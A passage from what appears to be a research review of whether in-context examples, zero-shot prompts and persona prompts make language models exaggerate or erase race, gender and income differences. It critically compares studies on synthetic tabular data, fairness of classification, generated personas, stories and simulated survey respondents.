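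Reversing the gap had a far larger effect than removing it. With instructions, switching from random to balanced examples moved the output by 0.3 points, while switching from balanced to reversed examples moved it by about 45. A fixed weight on the examples can't easily explain both results. The averages are imprecise, though, because the gap varied considerably between runs. They also ignore the gap's direction within each run, so random gaps in both directions would produce an average above zero even if a model had no consistent bias.

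With examples alone, the model may also have amplified the gap, from 40 points in the examples to an average of 52 points in the output. The evidence is modest because that average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points. The generated records also stayed close to the examples and covered very little of the variety in the real data. Adding instructions made the records more varied and reduced the reversed gap to 32 points.

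Subah found less support for the idea that more examples strengthen copying. The average gap was 7.4 points with 20 random examples and 13.3 with 40. There was little clear change after that, with average gaps of 14.4 points with 100 examples, 13.5 with 200 and 15.8 with 500. The standard deviations ranged from about 4 to 11 points.

Six fairness instructions, each combined with 40 balanced examples, gave mixed results. Telling the model to give both races an equal probability of the outcome left a gap of 14.1 points. A longer, more general instruction to treat racial groups equitably reduced the gap to 3.2 points, and an instruction to generate outcomes independently of race reduced it to 3.7. But a decision tree trained on data from the general instruction correctly predicted outcomes for only 52% of Black defendants and 53% of white defendants, compared with 60% and 61% without a fairness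 instruction. Subah argues that the real outcomes are biased, which would make agreement with them an unreliable measure of quality. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the generated outcomes are more realistic.

Two other studies report better results from controlling the generation process. *EPIC* (2024) found that balancing the number of examples from each class substantially improved the generated records for rare classes. The classes are outcomes to predict, so this finding concerns the quality of rare records and doesn't establish equal outcomes across races. *FairTabGen* (2025) used fairness constraints to generate health records from less than 1% of the source data. It reported fairer data with comparable performance, but the racial mix of the generated data remained skewed.

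### How far the results apply to written messages

A table with a race column must state a race in every row, so the model only chooses which race to enter. The experiments therefore measure group shares and links between groups and outcomes. The housing office can't use them to estimate how often a tenant's message about a broken car would mention race.

The office's prompt has only three examples, far fewer than the 20 or more in these studies. If the trend in Recasens and colleagues continues below 20, three examples would have less influence on group shares, but neither study tested so few. COMPAS and Adult are also widely used public datasets. Models may have been trained on them, and so may have learned their race and income patterns better than those of tenants in a particular city.

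The two main studies covered only five models: four open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters and a small commercial model from 2024. Qwen-70B's results on COMPAS and Adult differed so much that even testing a current model on one dataset would be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

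## Do examples make a model's decisions about people less fair?

The housing office could also ask a model to decide which real messages are urgent, using some past decisions in the prompt as examples. If every urgent example came from a white tenant, the model might use race to judge urgency, much as models repeat links between group and outcome in the records they generate. But here the tenants already exist, so the examples can only change how the model judges them.

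The main measure in this section is the gap in outcomes, which is the absolute value of the statistical parity difference, in percentage points. A gap isn't always a mistake, because if more men than women in a dataset have high incomes, a perfectly accurate model will predict high incomes for more men. Several studies therefore also compare error rates, such as how often a model correctly identifies high earners among women and among men.

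### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of two OpenAI models, includes an early comparison of decisions with and without examples. The models read descriptions of people from the Adult census data and predicted who earned more than $50,000. In one test of 200 people, the share of high earners was 50 percentage points higher among men than among women, while in the examples the two shares were equal.

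| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 gap | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 gap | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46 | 73.0% | 71 | 85.5% |
| 16 balanced | 25 | 67.5% | 38 | 78.0% |
| 32 balanced | 19 | 63.5% | 30 | 75.0% |

A model that predicted every income correctly would have had a gap of 50 points between men and women. GPT-4 overstated that gap by 21 points without examples and understated it by 20 with 32 examples, so the smaller gap is not clearly an improvement. Error rates are more informative because they compare men and women with the same true income level. On that measure, GPT-4's predictions for the two groups differed by up to 95 points without examples and by up to 13 with 32. The examples made GPT-4 treat similar men and women more alike, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

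In another test, the men and women being classified were equally likely to be high earners, so a perfect model would have predicted high incomes equally often for both. With 32 balanced examples, the gap between men and women was 3 points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. The gaps barely changed when the share of high earners in the examples differed by 50 points between men and women. When every man in the examples had a high income and every woman a low one, the gaps grew to 12 and 28 points.

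Those last figures are mixed evidence that skewed examples do harm, because the zero-shot gaps on the same kind of test set were 17 points for GPT-3.5 and 21 for GPT-4. Compared with no examples, the most extreme examples narrowed the gap for GPT-3.5 and widened it for GPT-4. Accuracy was highest with the most extreme examples, at 70.5% for GPT-3.5 and 79.0% for GPT-4, so someone who chose among these sets by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the widest gap.

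### Eight ways to pair groups with outcomes

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 four examples at a time and varied which groups and outcomes appeared together in them. The table shows the eight prompts and the gaps for two of the four datasets they tested: reading scores, where the groups are male and female students, and the COMPAS criminal-justice records, where they are Black and white defendants. "A" and "B" stand for the two groups, and "yes" and "no" for the two outcomes.

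| Prompt | The four examples | Reading gap | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | One each of A-yes, A-no, B-yes and B-no | 1.6 | 31.5 |
| 2 | As in 1, with the group removed | 3.4 | 32.6 |
| 3 | A-yes and A-no, plus copies with the group changed to B | 0.1 | 28.6 |
| 4 | As in 1, plus an instruction to ignore the group | 1.9 | 30.8 |
| 5 | Two A-no, two B-yes | 2.6 | 25.8 |
| 6 | Two A-yes, two B-no | 8.0 | 30.0 |
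| 7 | Two A-yes, two A-no | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| 8 | Two B-yes, two B-no | 4.5 | 26.7 |

The researchers call prompts 1–4 unbiased and prompts 5–8 biased. On average, the biased prompts had wider gaps on reading scores (5.6 points against 1.7) but narrower ones on COMPAS (27.4 against 30.9). Prompts 5 and 6 link the groups to outcomes in opposite ways, so a model that copied the link should have widened the COMPAS gap with one and narrowed it with the other. Both gaps were slightly narrower than with prompt 1, so four examples don't seem to have been enough to make the model copy the link.

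Removing the group from the examples didn't help much either, and it widened the gap on three of the four datasets. The matched copies in prompt 3 had the smallest gap of the four unbiased prompts on every dataset. But on COMPAS, the racial difference in how often the model correctly identified reoffenders rose from 28 points with prompt 1 to 32 with prompt 3.

The study also switched only the race in each defendant's record. With prompt 1, this changed 5.4% of the COMPAS decisions, far too few to explain a gap of 31.5 points. Most of the gap must have come from other details in the records, such as earlier charges and an existing risk score, so a fairer set of examples can't easily remove it.

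These results can't show whether examples are better or worse than none, because the study has no zero-shot condition. The researchers had found that GPT-3.5 needed examples to make accurate predictions in these fields. Even with examples, its accuracy on a German credit dataset was only 44–54%.

### Worst cases and averages

In *The Silent Amplifier* (2026), Guo, Gao and colleagues make the strongest claim that examples amplify bias. They started with simple sentences of the form "<person> feels <emotional word>", filled in with pronouns or first names associated with a gender or race, and used GPT-3.5 to make them sound more natural. The models had to label each of the resulting 8,640 sentences as joy, anger, sadness or fear. The person's gender or race doesn't affect the right answer, so unlike the income tests, this test has no real group difference for a model to reproduce.

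The researchers drew examples from a pool of 400 sentences in four ways:

- Random selection ignored the content of the sentences.
- Similarity selection took the sentences closest in meaning to the one in the test.
- Perplexity selection ranked sentences by how predictable the model found their wording.
- Selection by determinantal point process, a mathematical method for choosing sets, looked for examples that were both relevant and varied.

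They measured bias as the difference between groups in overall accuracy, in recall and in specific mistakes. Recall is the share of sentences with a given emotion that the model labels correctly, and the recall gap is the largest difference between groups for any of the four emotions. The mistake gap is the largest difference between groups in how often the model mistakes one particular emotion for another.

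Their most striking case is OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. Without examples, it recognised 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With examples, it recognised 88% of those about women but only 42% of those about men, and it labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear. For the other three emotions, adding examples narrowed the difference between women and men.

| Emotion | Women, no examples | Men, no examples | Women, with examples | Men, with examples |
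|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger | 55% | 87% | 66% | 57% |
| Fear | 92% | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| Joy | 83% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Sadness | 52% | 68% | 88% | 42% |

With examples in the prompt, the largest gap grew from 32 points (for anger) to 46 points (for sadness), but the average gap across the four emotions fell from 21 points to 14. Whether the examples made this model less fair therefore depends on whether the largest gap or the average gap matters more.

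Guo and colleagues repeated each test with different random seeds, which changed the sentences available as examples. Their headline result compares the highest gender or race bias across seeds with and without examples. The highest bias rose with examples, by amounts that varied across models, but this doesn't mean that average bias rose. The scales on their plots of changes in the average recall and mistake gaps extend mainly below zero, which suggests that examples usually reduced those gaps or left them about the same.

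Both results can be true because each new set of examples adds variation that a zero-shot prompt doesn't have, and more variation can raise the maximum while the average falls. With randomly chosen examples, OPT-6.7B had an average recall gap of 18 points but a maximum of 47. The maximum matters because an office would probably pick one set of examples and use it for every message, so a bad set would affect every decision.

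Higher accuracy didn't always come with a smaller gap. For OPT-13B, selecting examples by similarity instead of at random raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, but it also raised the average recall gap from 17 points to 21. The determinantal method had the highest accuracy of the three, at 89%, and the smallest gap, at 13 points.

Most of the models in the study are old, with OPT, GPT-J, GPT-neo and Llama 2 dating from 2021 to 2023. The one newer model, Ministral-8B, was tested only on detecting toxic comments. Similarity selection raised its accuracy from 83% to 86%, but the largest gap in mistakes between genders rose from 22 to 56 points. The average gap rose only from 13 to 15 points, so the problem again came mainly from unlucky draws of examples.

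### How much of the bias is already in the model?

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked whether prompts change a model's biases or mostly pass them on. They gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who the pronoun referred to. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. They measured the bias for an occupation as the difference between how often the model picks it for male pronouns and for female pronouns.

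The researchers measured this bias across 40 occupations in four open models, using the probabilities each model gave to different continuations, its answers to a zero-shot question, and its answers after three examples. Occupations that leaned male or female in a model's own probabilities leaned the same way, and to a similar relative degree, after prompting. The correlation was at least 0.94 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

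Three examples also barely changed the size of the bias. The average across occupations fell from 27.8 points to 25.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 28.2 to 27.1 in Falcon 40B, and rose from 9.9 to 11.2 in Llama 3 70B. The main drawback was that Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 93% to 82%.

A high correlation doesn't mean that examples have no effect, though. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be perfect. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples, the average bias depended on what those examples contained:

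- Examples that confirmed stereotypes raised it to 30.6 points, with 97% accuracy.
- Examples that contradicted stereotypes lowered it to 20.6 points, with 91% accuracy.
- A mixture that included questions with no clear answer lowered it to 18.3 points, with 83% accuracy.

The zero-shot prompt had an average bias of 27.8 points and 95% accuracy. Examples that contradicted stereotypes and gave more weight to the occupations with the strongest bias lowered the average further, to 15.1 points. In all these cases, the correlation with the model's own bias stayed at 0.90 or above, so the examples could weaken or strengthen the existing pattern of bias without replacing it.

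Statements that directly reversed the stereotypes had a larger effect. Telling Llama 3 8B that most people in an occupation were of the less expected gender reduced the average bias to 9.3 points and reversed the correlation, with 96% accuracy. But a stronger version left Falcon's correlation at 0.87, so the method doesn't work on every model.

These findings make it unlikely that examples are the main source of bias in a typical prompt, but they don't rule out examples adding a bias of their own. In Guo and colleagues' sadness test, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness more often in men when the prompt had no examples, but far more often in women when it had them. Passing on an existing bias wouldn't reverse its direction. The two studies also use different tasks, and Sivakumar and colleagues report correlations without claiming that a model's own bias causes its biased answers.

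### Do balanced or carefully chosen examples help?

A bad set of examples can be harmful, so an obvious remedy is to choose a better one. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a zero-shot prompt with eight ways of choosing 16 examples, mainly using GPT-4o mini, on data about income, reoffending and credit-card default. Unlike much earlier work, the study kept the real mix of groups and outcomes in the test data.

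On average across the eight methods, examples narrowed the gap in five of the six tasks. The table shows three of the methods, with the gap in points followed by accuracy. Balanced examples include equal numbers from each group and equal numbers with each outcome. The search method, FCG-S1, starts with representative records. It repeatedly modifies sets of examples and keeps those that do well on both fairness and accuracy, then picks a balanced set from the results.

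| Task | No examples | Random | Balanced | Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, by sex | 26.2 (76.8%) | 14.5 (77.5%) | 15.6 (78.0%) | 8.8 (81.7%) |
| Income, by race | 21.3 (76.7%) | 12.4 (78.9%) | 15.1 (76.4%) | 6.8 (81.0%) |
| Reoffending, by sex | 23.6 (64.2%) | 21.3 (59.1%) | 1.5 (64.0%) | 15.6 (63.8%) |
| Reoffending, by race | 60.8 (64.3%) | 39.3 (63.0%) | 55.1 (60.8%) | 15.5 (59.4%) |
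| Default, by sex | 8.7 (77.9%) | 1.6 (64.4%) | 2.5 (71.1%) | 1.4 (63.9%) |
| Default, by age | 1.8 (77.9%) | 10.0 (67.4%) | 6.7 (67.9%) | 1.4 (64.5%) |

Random examples produced a smaller gap than balanced ones in four of the six tasks, so much of the improvement over the zero-shot prompt seems to come from having real examples at all. They may show the model how common each outcome is, or draw its attention to more useful details. Including equal numbers of Black and white tenants in the housing office's examples would be a weak guarantee of fair decisions.

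The search method narrowed the gap in every task, but accuracy alone doesn't capture how much this worsened the predictions. On income by sex, accuracy rose by about five points while the F1 score, which here gives both outcomes equal weight, fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The model probably predicted high incomes for fewer people, which can shrink the gap without making the treatment more equal. If two groups' rates fall from 30% and 15% to 10% and 5%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, but one rate is still twice the other. In this case the treatment did become more equal, because the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised high earners fell from 18 points to 3. On reoffending by race, F1 fell much further, from 0.64 to 0.50.

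In the default tasks, the drop in accuracy overstates how much the examples hurt performance. Most customers in the data didn't default, so a model can have high accuracy by approving nearly everyone. With examples, average accuracy by sex fell from 78% to 67%, but F1 rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59.

Changing the labels was the least successful approach. The researchers deliberately gave some examples the wrong outcome to weaken the link between group and outcome. In the reoffending task, this narrowed the racial gap from 61 points to 24, but accuracy fell to 44%, worse than a coin toss. For sex, the gap grew slightly and accuracy fell to 52%.

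More capable models still had this problem. When GPT-5 predicted income, false labels reduced its accuracy from 83% to 54% and left the racial gap at about 16 points. Examples in general also helped some newer models more than others. Averaged over the eight methods, the racial gap fell from 31 points to 13 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 19 to 14 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed in GPT-5, and rose from 15 to 18 in Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These models date from 2025, and later ones may respond differently.

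The choice of test data can make examples look more effective than they are. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the same methods on equal numbers of men and women with each outcome, the average income gap was 7.4 points, compared with 16.2 on a random sample of the real data.

### Examples matched to each person

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2025), chose new examples for every person the model had to judge. Their method works as follows:

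1. Ask the model for zero-shot predictions and use them as the labels, so that no one has to supply the correct answers.
2. For each woman in the test, find similar women. For each man, find similar men.
3. Choose how many of these examples have the favourable outcome, with a separate proportion for women and men.
4. Try all 36 combinations of six proportions for each sex, and keep one that has good accuracy and a small difference in outcomes.

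They measured fairness as the ratio of the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes to the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. On the Adult data, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93 for Mistral 7B, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. For Llama 3 8B, the ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94 and accuracy fell from 77% to 76%. The ratio improved in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, and accuracy changed by between −5 and +7 points.

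The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the test data to find prompts with a ratio of at least 0.9, so the final results were selected to meet that threshold. More equal rates of favourable outcomes also didn't always come with more equal error rates. In one income dataset, Mistral 7B's ratio of favourable outcomes rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but its ratio of error rates fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

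The similarity of the examples mattered, because when the researchers used random examples with the same proportions of favourable outcomes, changing those proportions had no consistent effect. This may help explain why simple balancing did so little for GPT-4o mini. The method deliberately gives the model different examples for women and men, so two applicants who differ only in sex would get different prompts. That might be hard to defend even if it equalised the overall rates.

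### Evidence from medical images

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, with eight examples. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. They measured the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups, averaged over gender, race and ethnicity.

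Without examples, the average difference was 9.9 points. Random examples reduced it to 6.1, and the researchers' method, which balances groups and outcomes and looks for similar cases, reduced it to 5.8. As with the income data, random examples brought most of the improvement. Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.9% without examples to 65.0% with random examples and 66.4% with the researchers' method. However, the racial difference was larger with the researchers' method than with random examples, at 7.1 points against 5.6.

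Even this ranking is uncertain. A second table in the paper lists different results for the balanced method with eight examples, and they are the same as the main table's results for similarity selection. The researchers also report that less balanced examples were correlated with larger differences in accuracy, but the comparison has only nine data points, and some attributes have much smaller groups than others. Small groups are harder to balance and their accuracy is noisier, so the correlation doesn't show that imbalance caused the unfairness.

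### Training the prompt to ignore a group

Guo and colleagues' remedy, Remind with Bias-aware Embedding (ReBE), leaves the examples unchanged and places a short series of trained numerical vectors before the text. The model processes these vectors as if they were words, and its own weights don't change.

Training has two aims. The first is to make the model's internal representations of sentences similar if they express the same emotion about different groups, and dissimilar if they express different emotions about the same group. The second is to keep the answers accurate. Both are necessary. When the researchers trained GPT-J only for the first, its average recall gap fell to 2 points, but its accuracy fell to 26%, about the same as guessing among four emotions.

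Training the prompt with both of ReBE's aims reduced OPT-6.7B's highest recall gap from 47 points to 32 when the examples were random, but accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Gender-balanced examples did about as well, with a highest gap of 33 points and 80% accuracy. The determinantal method, which chooses relevant and varied examples and needs no training, did better than both, with a highest gap of 27 points and 87% accuracy. Adding ReBE to it reduced the gap only to 25 points and left accuracy unchanged.

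ReBE also needs labelled sentences with known groups and access to the model's internal vectors. An office that only exchanges text with a commercial model couldn't use it.

### When a conventional classifier is better

An office with thousands of past decisions might not need a language model to sort its cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on the full datasets and applied eight established methods of reducing bias. On average, these classifiers had a 48% smaller gap than GPT-4o mini with examples, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. In predictions of reoffending, the average racial gap was 12 points, compared with 39 for the language model.

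When records are scarce, a language model given examples can make fairer predictions than a conventional classifier. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a classifier with a fairness constraint on only 50 Adult records. It reached 76% accuracy and a ratio of 0.57 between women's and men's favourable outcomes. Llama 3 8B with matched examples had the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.94, but its prompt was chosen on the test data, which gave it an advantage.

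## Do models exaggerate race and income without any examples?

If the housing office deleted its three sample messages, the model could still overstate race or income. Without examples, models exaggerate group traits in the self-descriptions, stories, job profiles and survey answers they write. They also shrink or erase some differences that exist among real people.

### How models write as a member of a group

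Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared model-written personas with real people's self-descriptions. They asked participants in the United States six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day". After removing answers that might have come from AI, they had 756 answers from 126 people.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions, using prompts such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". Some prompts gave only the participant's race, while the most detailed also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. Combining 126 participants, three models and four levels of detail produced 1,512 personas.

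To find the words that set a group apart, the researchers gave each word a score:

score = (log-odds of the word in the group's texts − log-odds in the white personas' texts) / standard error

A score above 1.96 means the word is more common in the group's texts than chance would easily explain. The ten most distinctive words for the Hispanic personas included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa", "arroz" (rice) and "heritage", while those for the Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "design" and "god".

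The models' language was also more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. Words such as "resilience" and "vibrant" are compliments, so a filter for hostile language would miss this kind of stereotyping.

With only race in the prompt, personas were also much more alike in some groups than in others. The diversity score was 1.68 for white personas but only 1.11 for Asian and 1.10 for American Indian ones. Human answers in these groups scored between 1.85 and 1.92. All these scores are higher than the paper's formula can produce, so their scale is unclear and only the comparison is useful. Giving everyone of the same race the same prompt should cause some repetition, but it doesn't explain the difference between groups, because the white personas also shared a prompt.

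The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the participants answered questions about themselves while the models were prompted to write as someone of a stated race. Some of the difference therefore comes from stating race in the prompt. This makes the result a less useful measure of what models do when race isn't mentioned, but it is still relevant to the housing office, whose persona-only prompt starts the same way. Race remained the main theme even with a fuller profile.

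Researchers had already described this pattern as caricature. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compared words in a similar way and found portrayals that were positive but stereotyped. CoMPosT, a framework from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), defines a caricature as text that is distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified person and that emphasises the persona's typical traits more than the topic calls for. A Spanish-speaking tenant's request for a form in Spanish meets only the first condition, but a request to pay rent in two parts that brings up the tenant's heritage and resilience probably meets both.

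### One stated attribute can bring others with it

A prompt that says only that a person has a low income leaves the model to choose their education, family and origin. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) studied these choices in more than 650,000 short stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as "a person with a low income", and a scenario, such as finding a job or dealing with illness. Three models then extracted the character's other attributes from the story.

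The researchers looked for attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as they would if they were unrelated. The ratio of actual to expected frequency is called lift. For example, if 20% of all characters had only a basic education, but 52% of low-income characters did, the lift would be 52/20 = 2.6. The table shows some of the associations with low income that human raters considered harmful.

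| Attribute of low-income characters | Models with the association (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic education | 23 | 2.6 |
| Precarious employment | 22 | 2.5 |
| Widowed | 14 | 3.1 |
| Single | 8 | 2.3 |
| Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 2.3 |
| Illiterate | 3 | 3.0 |

The association with basic education appeared in every model, while the associations with immigration and African origin appeared in only a few. High-income characters were Jewish more often than expected in ten models, with a lift of 3.5.

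These figures don't show that the models exaggerated, because lift compares the stories with one another and not with real people. Low income and limited education go together in real life too. To show exaggeration, the researchers would need to check whether each link is stronger in the stories than in the population. The human raters judged harm separately from accuracy, since a link can be real and still reinforce a stereotype when nearly every story repeats it.

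If the office asked a model to review its test messages, the model might miss such stereotypes. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked models to rate the associations, the models rated the socioeconomic ones as less harmful than 247 human raters did. Every model also wrote stories containing associations that it rated as harmful.

### Who appears when the prompt names no group

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, left the choice of group entirely to the model. They asked for the profile of someone in a given occupation in the United States, without specifying race or gender. However, the required output had fields for gender, ethnicity and salary. The study therefore shows which race a model picks when it has to pick one, and can't show how often it would bring up race on its own.

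The audit compared model-generated profiles for 41 occupations with official US employment data. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each generated 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated 1,000. That comes to about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper gives the total as over 1.5 million.

On average, the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers were too high by 17 and 12 percentage points, and the shares of white and Black workers were too low by 31 and 9 points. The shortfall for Black workers is large relative to their share of the workforce, which is much smaller than that of white workers, and Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations.

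Some of the shortfall in white workers probably comes from how the two sources count race. In the official data, a Hispanic worker can also count as white, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles. But this can't explain why the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points too high across the four models. In Gemini's profiles, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic.

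The average for Asian workers is also misleading because it includes extreme cases. Mistral's profiles, for example, overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 percentage points. In occupations with a typical share of Asian workers, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all produced slightly too few Asian workers.

Much of the distortion came from models repeating one answer. A model that gives an occupation's most common group almost every time exaggerates that group's share. In DeepSeek's median occupation, 97% of the profiles had the same race, compared with 86% for Mistral, 79% for GPT-4 and 62% for Gemini.

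The group a model repeated wasn't always the real majority, though. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, 27 had the wrong majority gender, and 20 of those made women the majority in a male-dominated job. Zheng and colleagues found a similar excess of women among invented chief executives. The researchers suggest that efforts to reduce bias after training have overcorrected in some models, which is plausible but untested here.

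The models exaggerated the division of men and women between occupations but nearly erased the difference in their pay. In the occupations with enough data, the median pay gap in the official figures was $7,592 in men's favour, while in the profiles it was zero for three models and $750 for Gemini.

### Gaps between groups in survey answers

Survey answers offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's answers for each group with those of real people. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested digital twins, which are synthetic respondents based on the profiles of individual people. They compared the twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their answers were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults.

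In the report section *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew Research Center found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. Pew interviews only real people for its own polls, so it has some stake in this result, but academic researchers have found the same problem in other surveys.

The exaggeration can be large. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographics of respondents to a US survey or an international one, then asked the models to answer as those people. Political leaning explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers about confidence in banks, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans.

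That example concerns politics, and race may have a smaller effect. But Chen and colleagues found that demographics influenced the models' answers too much for nearly every combination of question and group they tested. When they compared groups as a company choosing its customers might, the gaps in the models' answers were two to four times the real size. A company relying on those answers would have chosen the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

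Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. The study gave persona prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, including health, employment and crime, and the groups differed in race, income, education, sex, age or employment.

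On some questions, the models missed real differences between groups in access to services and other everyday experiences. On others, they exaggerated differences by race, sex and education. Accuracy was lower for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with low incomes, less education or no job. If the housing office asked a model whether low-income tenants have more trouble getting repairs, the model might report no difference where a large one exists.

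The models' answers for each group were also less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been. A model can do worse than that average, which ignores group differences, just by exaggerating them. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another support a policy, and the average is 50%. Using the average for both groups gives an error of 5 points for each. A model that triples the gap, with answers of 35% and 65%, is off by 10 points for each.

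More generally, suppose a model gets the average right but multiplies each group's distance from it by *k*. Its error is then |*k* − 1| times the error from guessing the average for every group, so the model does better than that guess only if *k* is between 0 and 2. The two- to fourfold gaps that Chen and colleagues found would be enough to remove this advantage. But exaggeration probably isn't the only reason for Ratto's result, because the models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

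### How one model can exaggerate and erase differences

One explanation is that models give the typical answer for a group too often. In a simple case, a model always chooses each group's most common answer:

| Real "yes" answers | Real gap | Model's "yes" answers | Model's gap |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

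The same rule exaggerates the smaller gap and erases the larger one. In both rows, it also removes all disagreement within each group. The rule could explain the near-universal answers in the Pew test. It could also explain the missing differences in access to services, if most people in every group have access. No one has tested that explanation on Ratto's questions.

*Answering the persona, not the person* provides evidence that real models behave somewhat like this. The researchers built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the profiles of people in a European survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions. The synthetic answers were closer to the typical answer for each profile than real people's answers were. Profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. Measured against the same human variation, the figure was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

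The models also relied heavily on a few details, usually those closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for people. The respondent's country accounted for a smaller share of the models' answers than of people's. A model can therefore exaggerate differences linked to one detail and understate those linked to another.

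In the housing office's case, income might dominate the answers about rent support but have little influence on the answers about noisy neighbours, whatever the real differences are. Removing the dominant detail may not help much. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail, the next most influential one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. If a profile includes both race and neighbourhood, deleting race could give neighbourhood more weight.

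The direction of the error also depends on the model. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured different groups, varying arbitrarily by model and topic. Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Testing one model on one topic therefore gives only weak evidence about whether another model will exaggerate.

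### What a zero-shot baseline can and cannot separate

To find out whether examples cause exaggeration, researchers need to know what the model does without them. Suppose the housing office tests two models and measures how often a message mentions the tenant's race:

| Source of the messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real tenants | 5% | 5% |
| Model without examples | 30% | 90% |
| Examples in the prompt | 67% | 67% |
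| Model with examples | 80% | 80% |

With examples, both models mention race in 80% of messages, which is more than in either the real messages or the examples. Compared with zero-shot prompts, the examples raised Model A's rate by 50 points and lowered Model B's by 10. Model B's result could be a compromise between its zero-shot rate and the rate in the examples, but Model A's can't be, because it is higher than both. Without the zero-shot results, the office would probably blame the examples for both models' high rates.

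The studies of personas, stories and job profiles show that models can produce stereotyped or skewed output without examples, but not whether adding examples would make it better or worse. Even comparing prompts with and without examples wouldn't isolate the effect of race in the examples, so Recasens and colleagues compared altered examples with unaltered ones.

A zero-shot result also depends on the instructions, the output fields and the method of picking tokens, not only on what the model learned in training. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that shared training data caused the patterns in their job profiles, because the patterns appeared in models from four companies. But they used one fixed prompt and acknowledge that the models may have responded to its wording in similar ways. Testing several wordings would help separate these explanations. Comparing the same model before and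 after tuning could show which patterns existed before tuning.

Training and examples sometimes contribute to the same error. If an example mentions a low income and the model adds a limited education, the income came from the example and the link between income and education probably came from training. Removing either could prevent the error, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to each.

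Group differences among synthetic respondents could come from the demographic label or from the other information the model has about a person. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests this by attaching different demographic profiles to people's records and grouping the answers by the profile shown. If a white tenant's record is given a Black tenant's profile and the answers move towards those for other Black profiles, the label is affecting them. Comparing the answers with real group averages could miss this, because a model that answered from the label alone might still reproduce a known difference between groups.

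## What does a persona, a situation or a set of examples each add to a prompt?

The housing office could describe a tenant, describe the tenant's problem, show the model some sample messages, or do all three. None of the studies in this section tested persona-only, situational and few-shot prompts on the same task with the same model. They also used different measures, so ranking the formats by scores from different studies would be a mistake. The useful comparisons are between prompts within one study.

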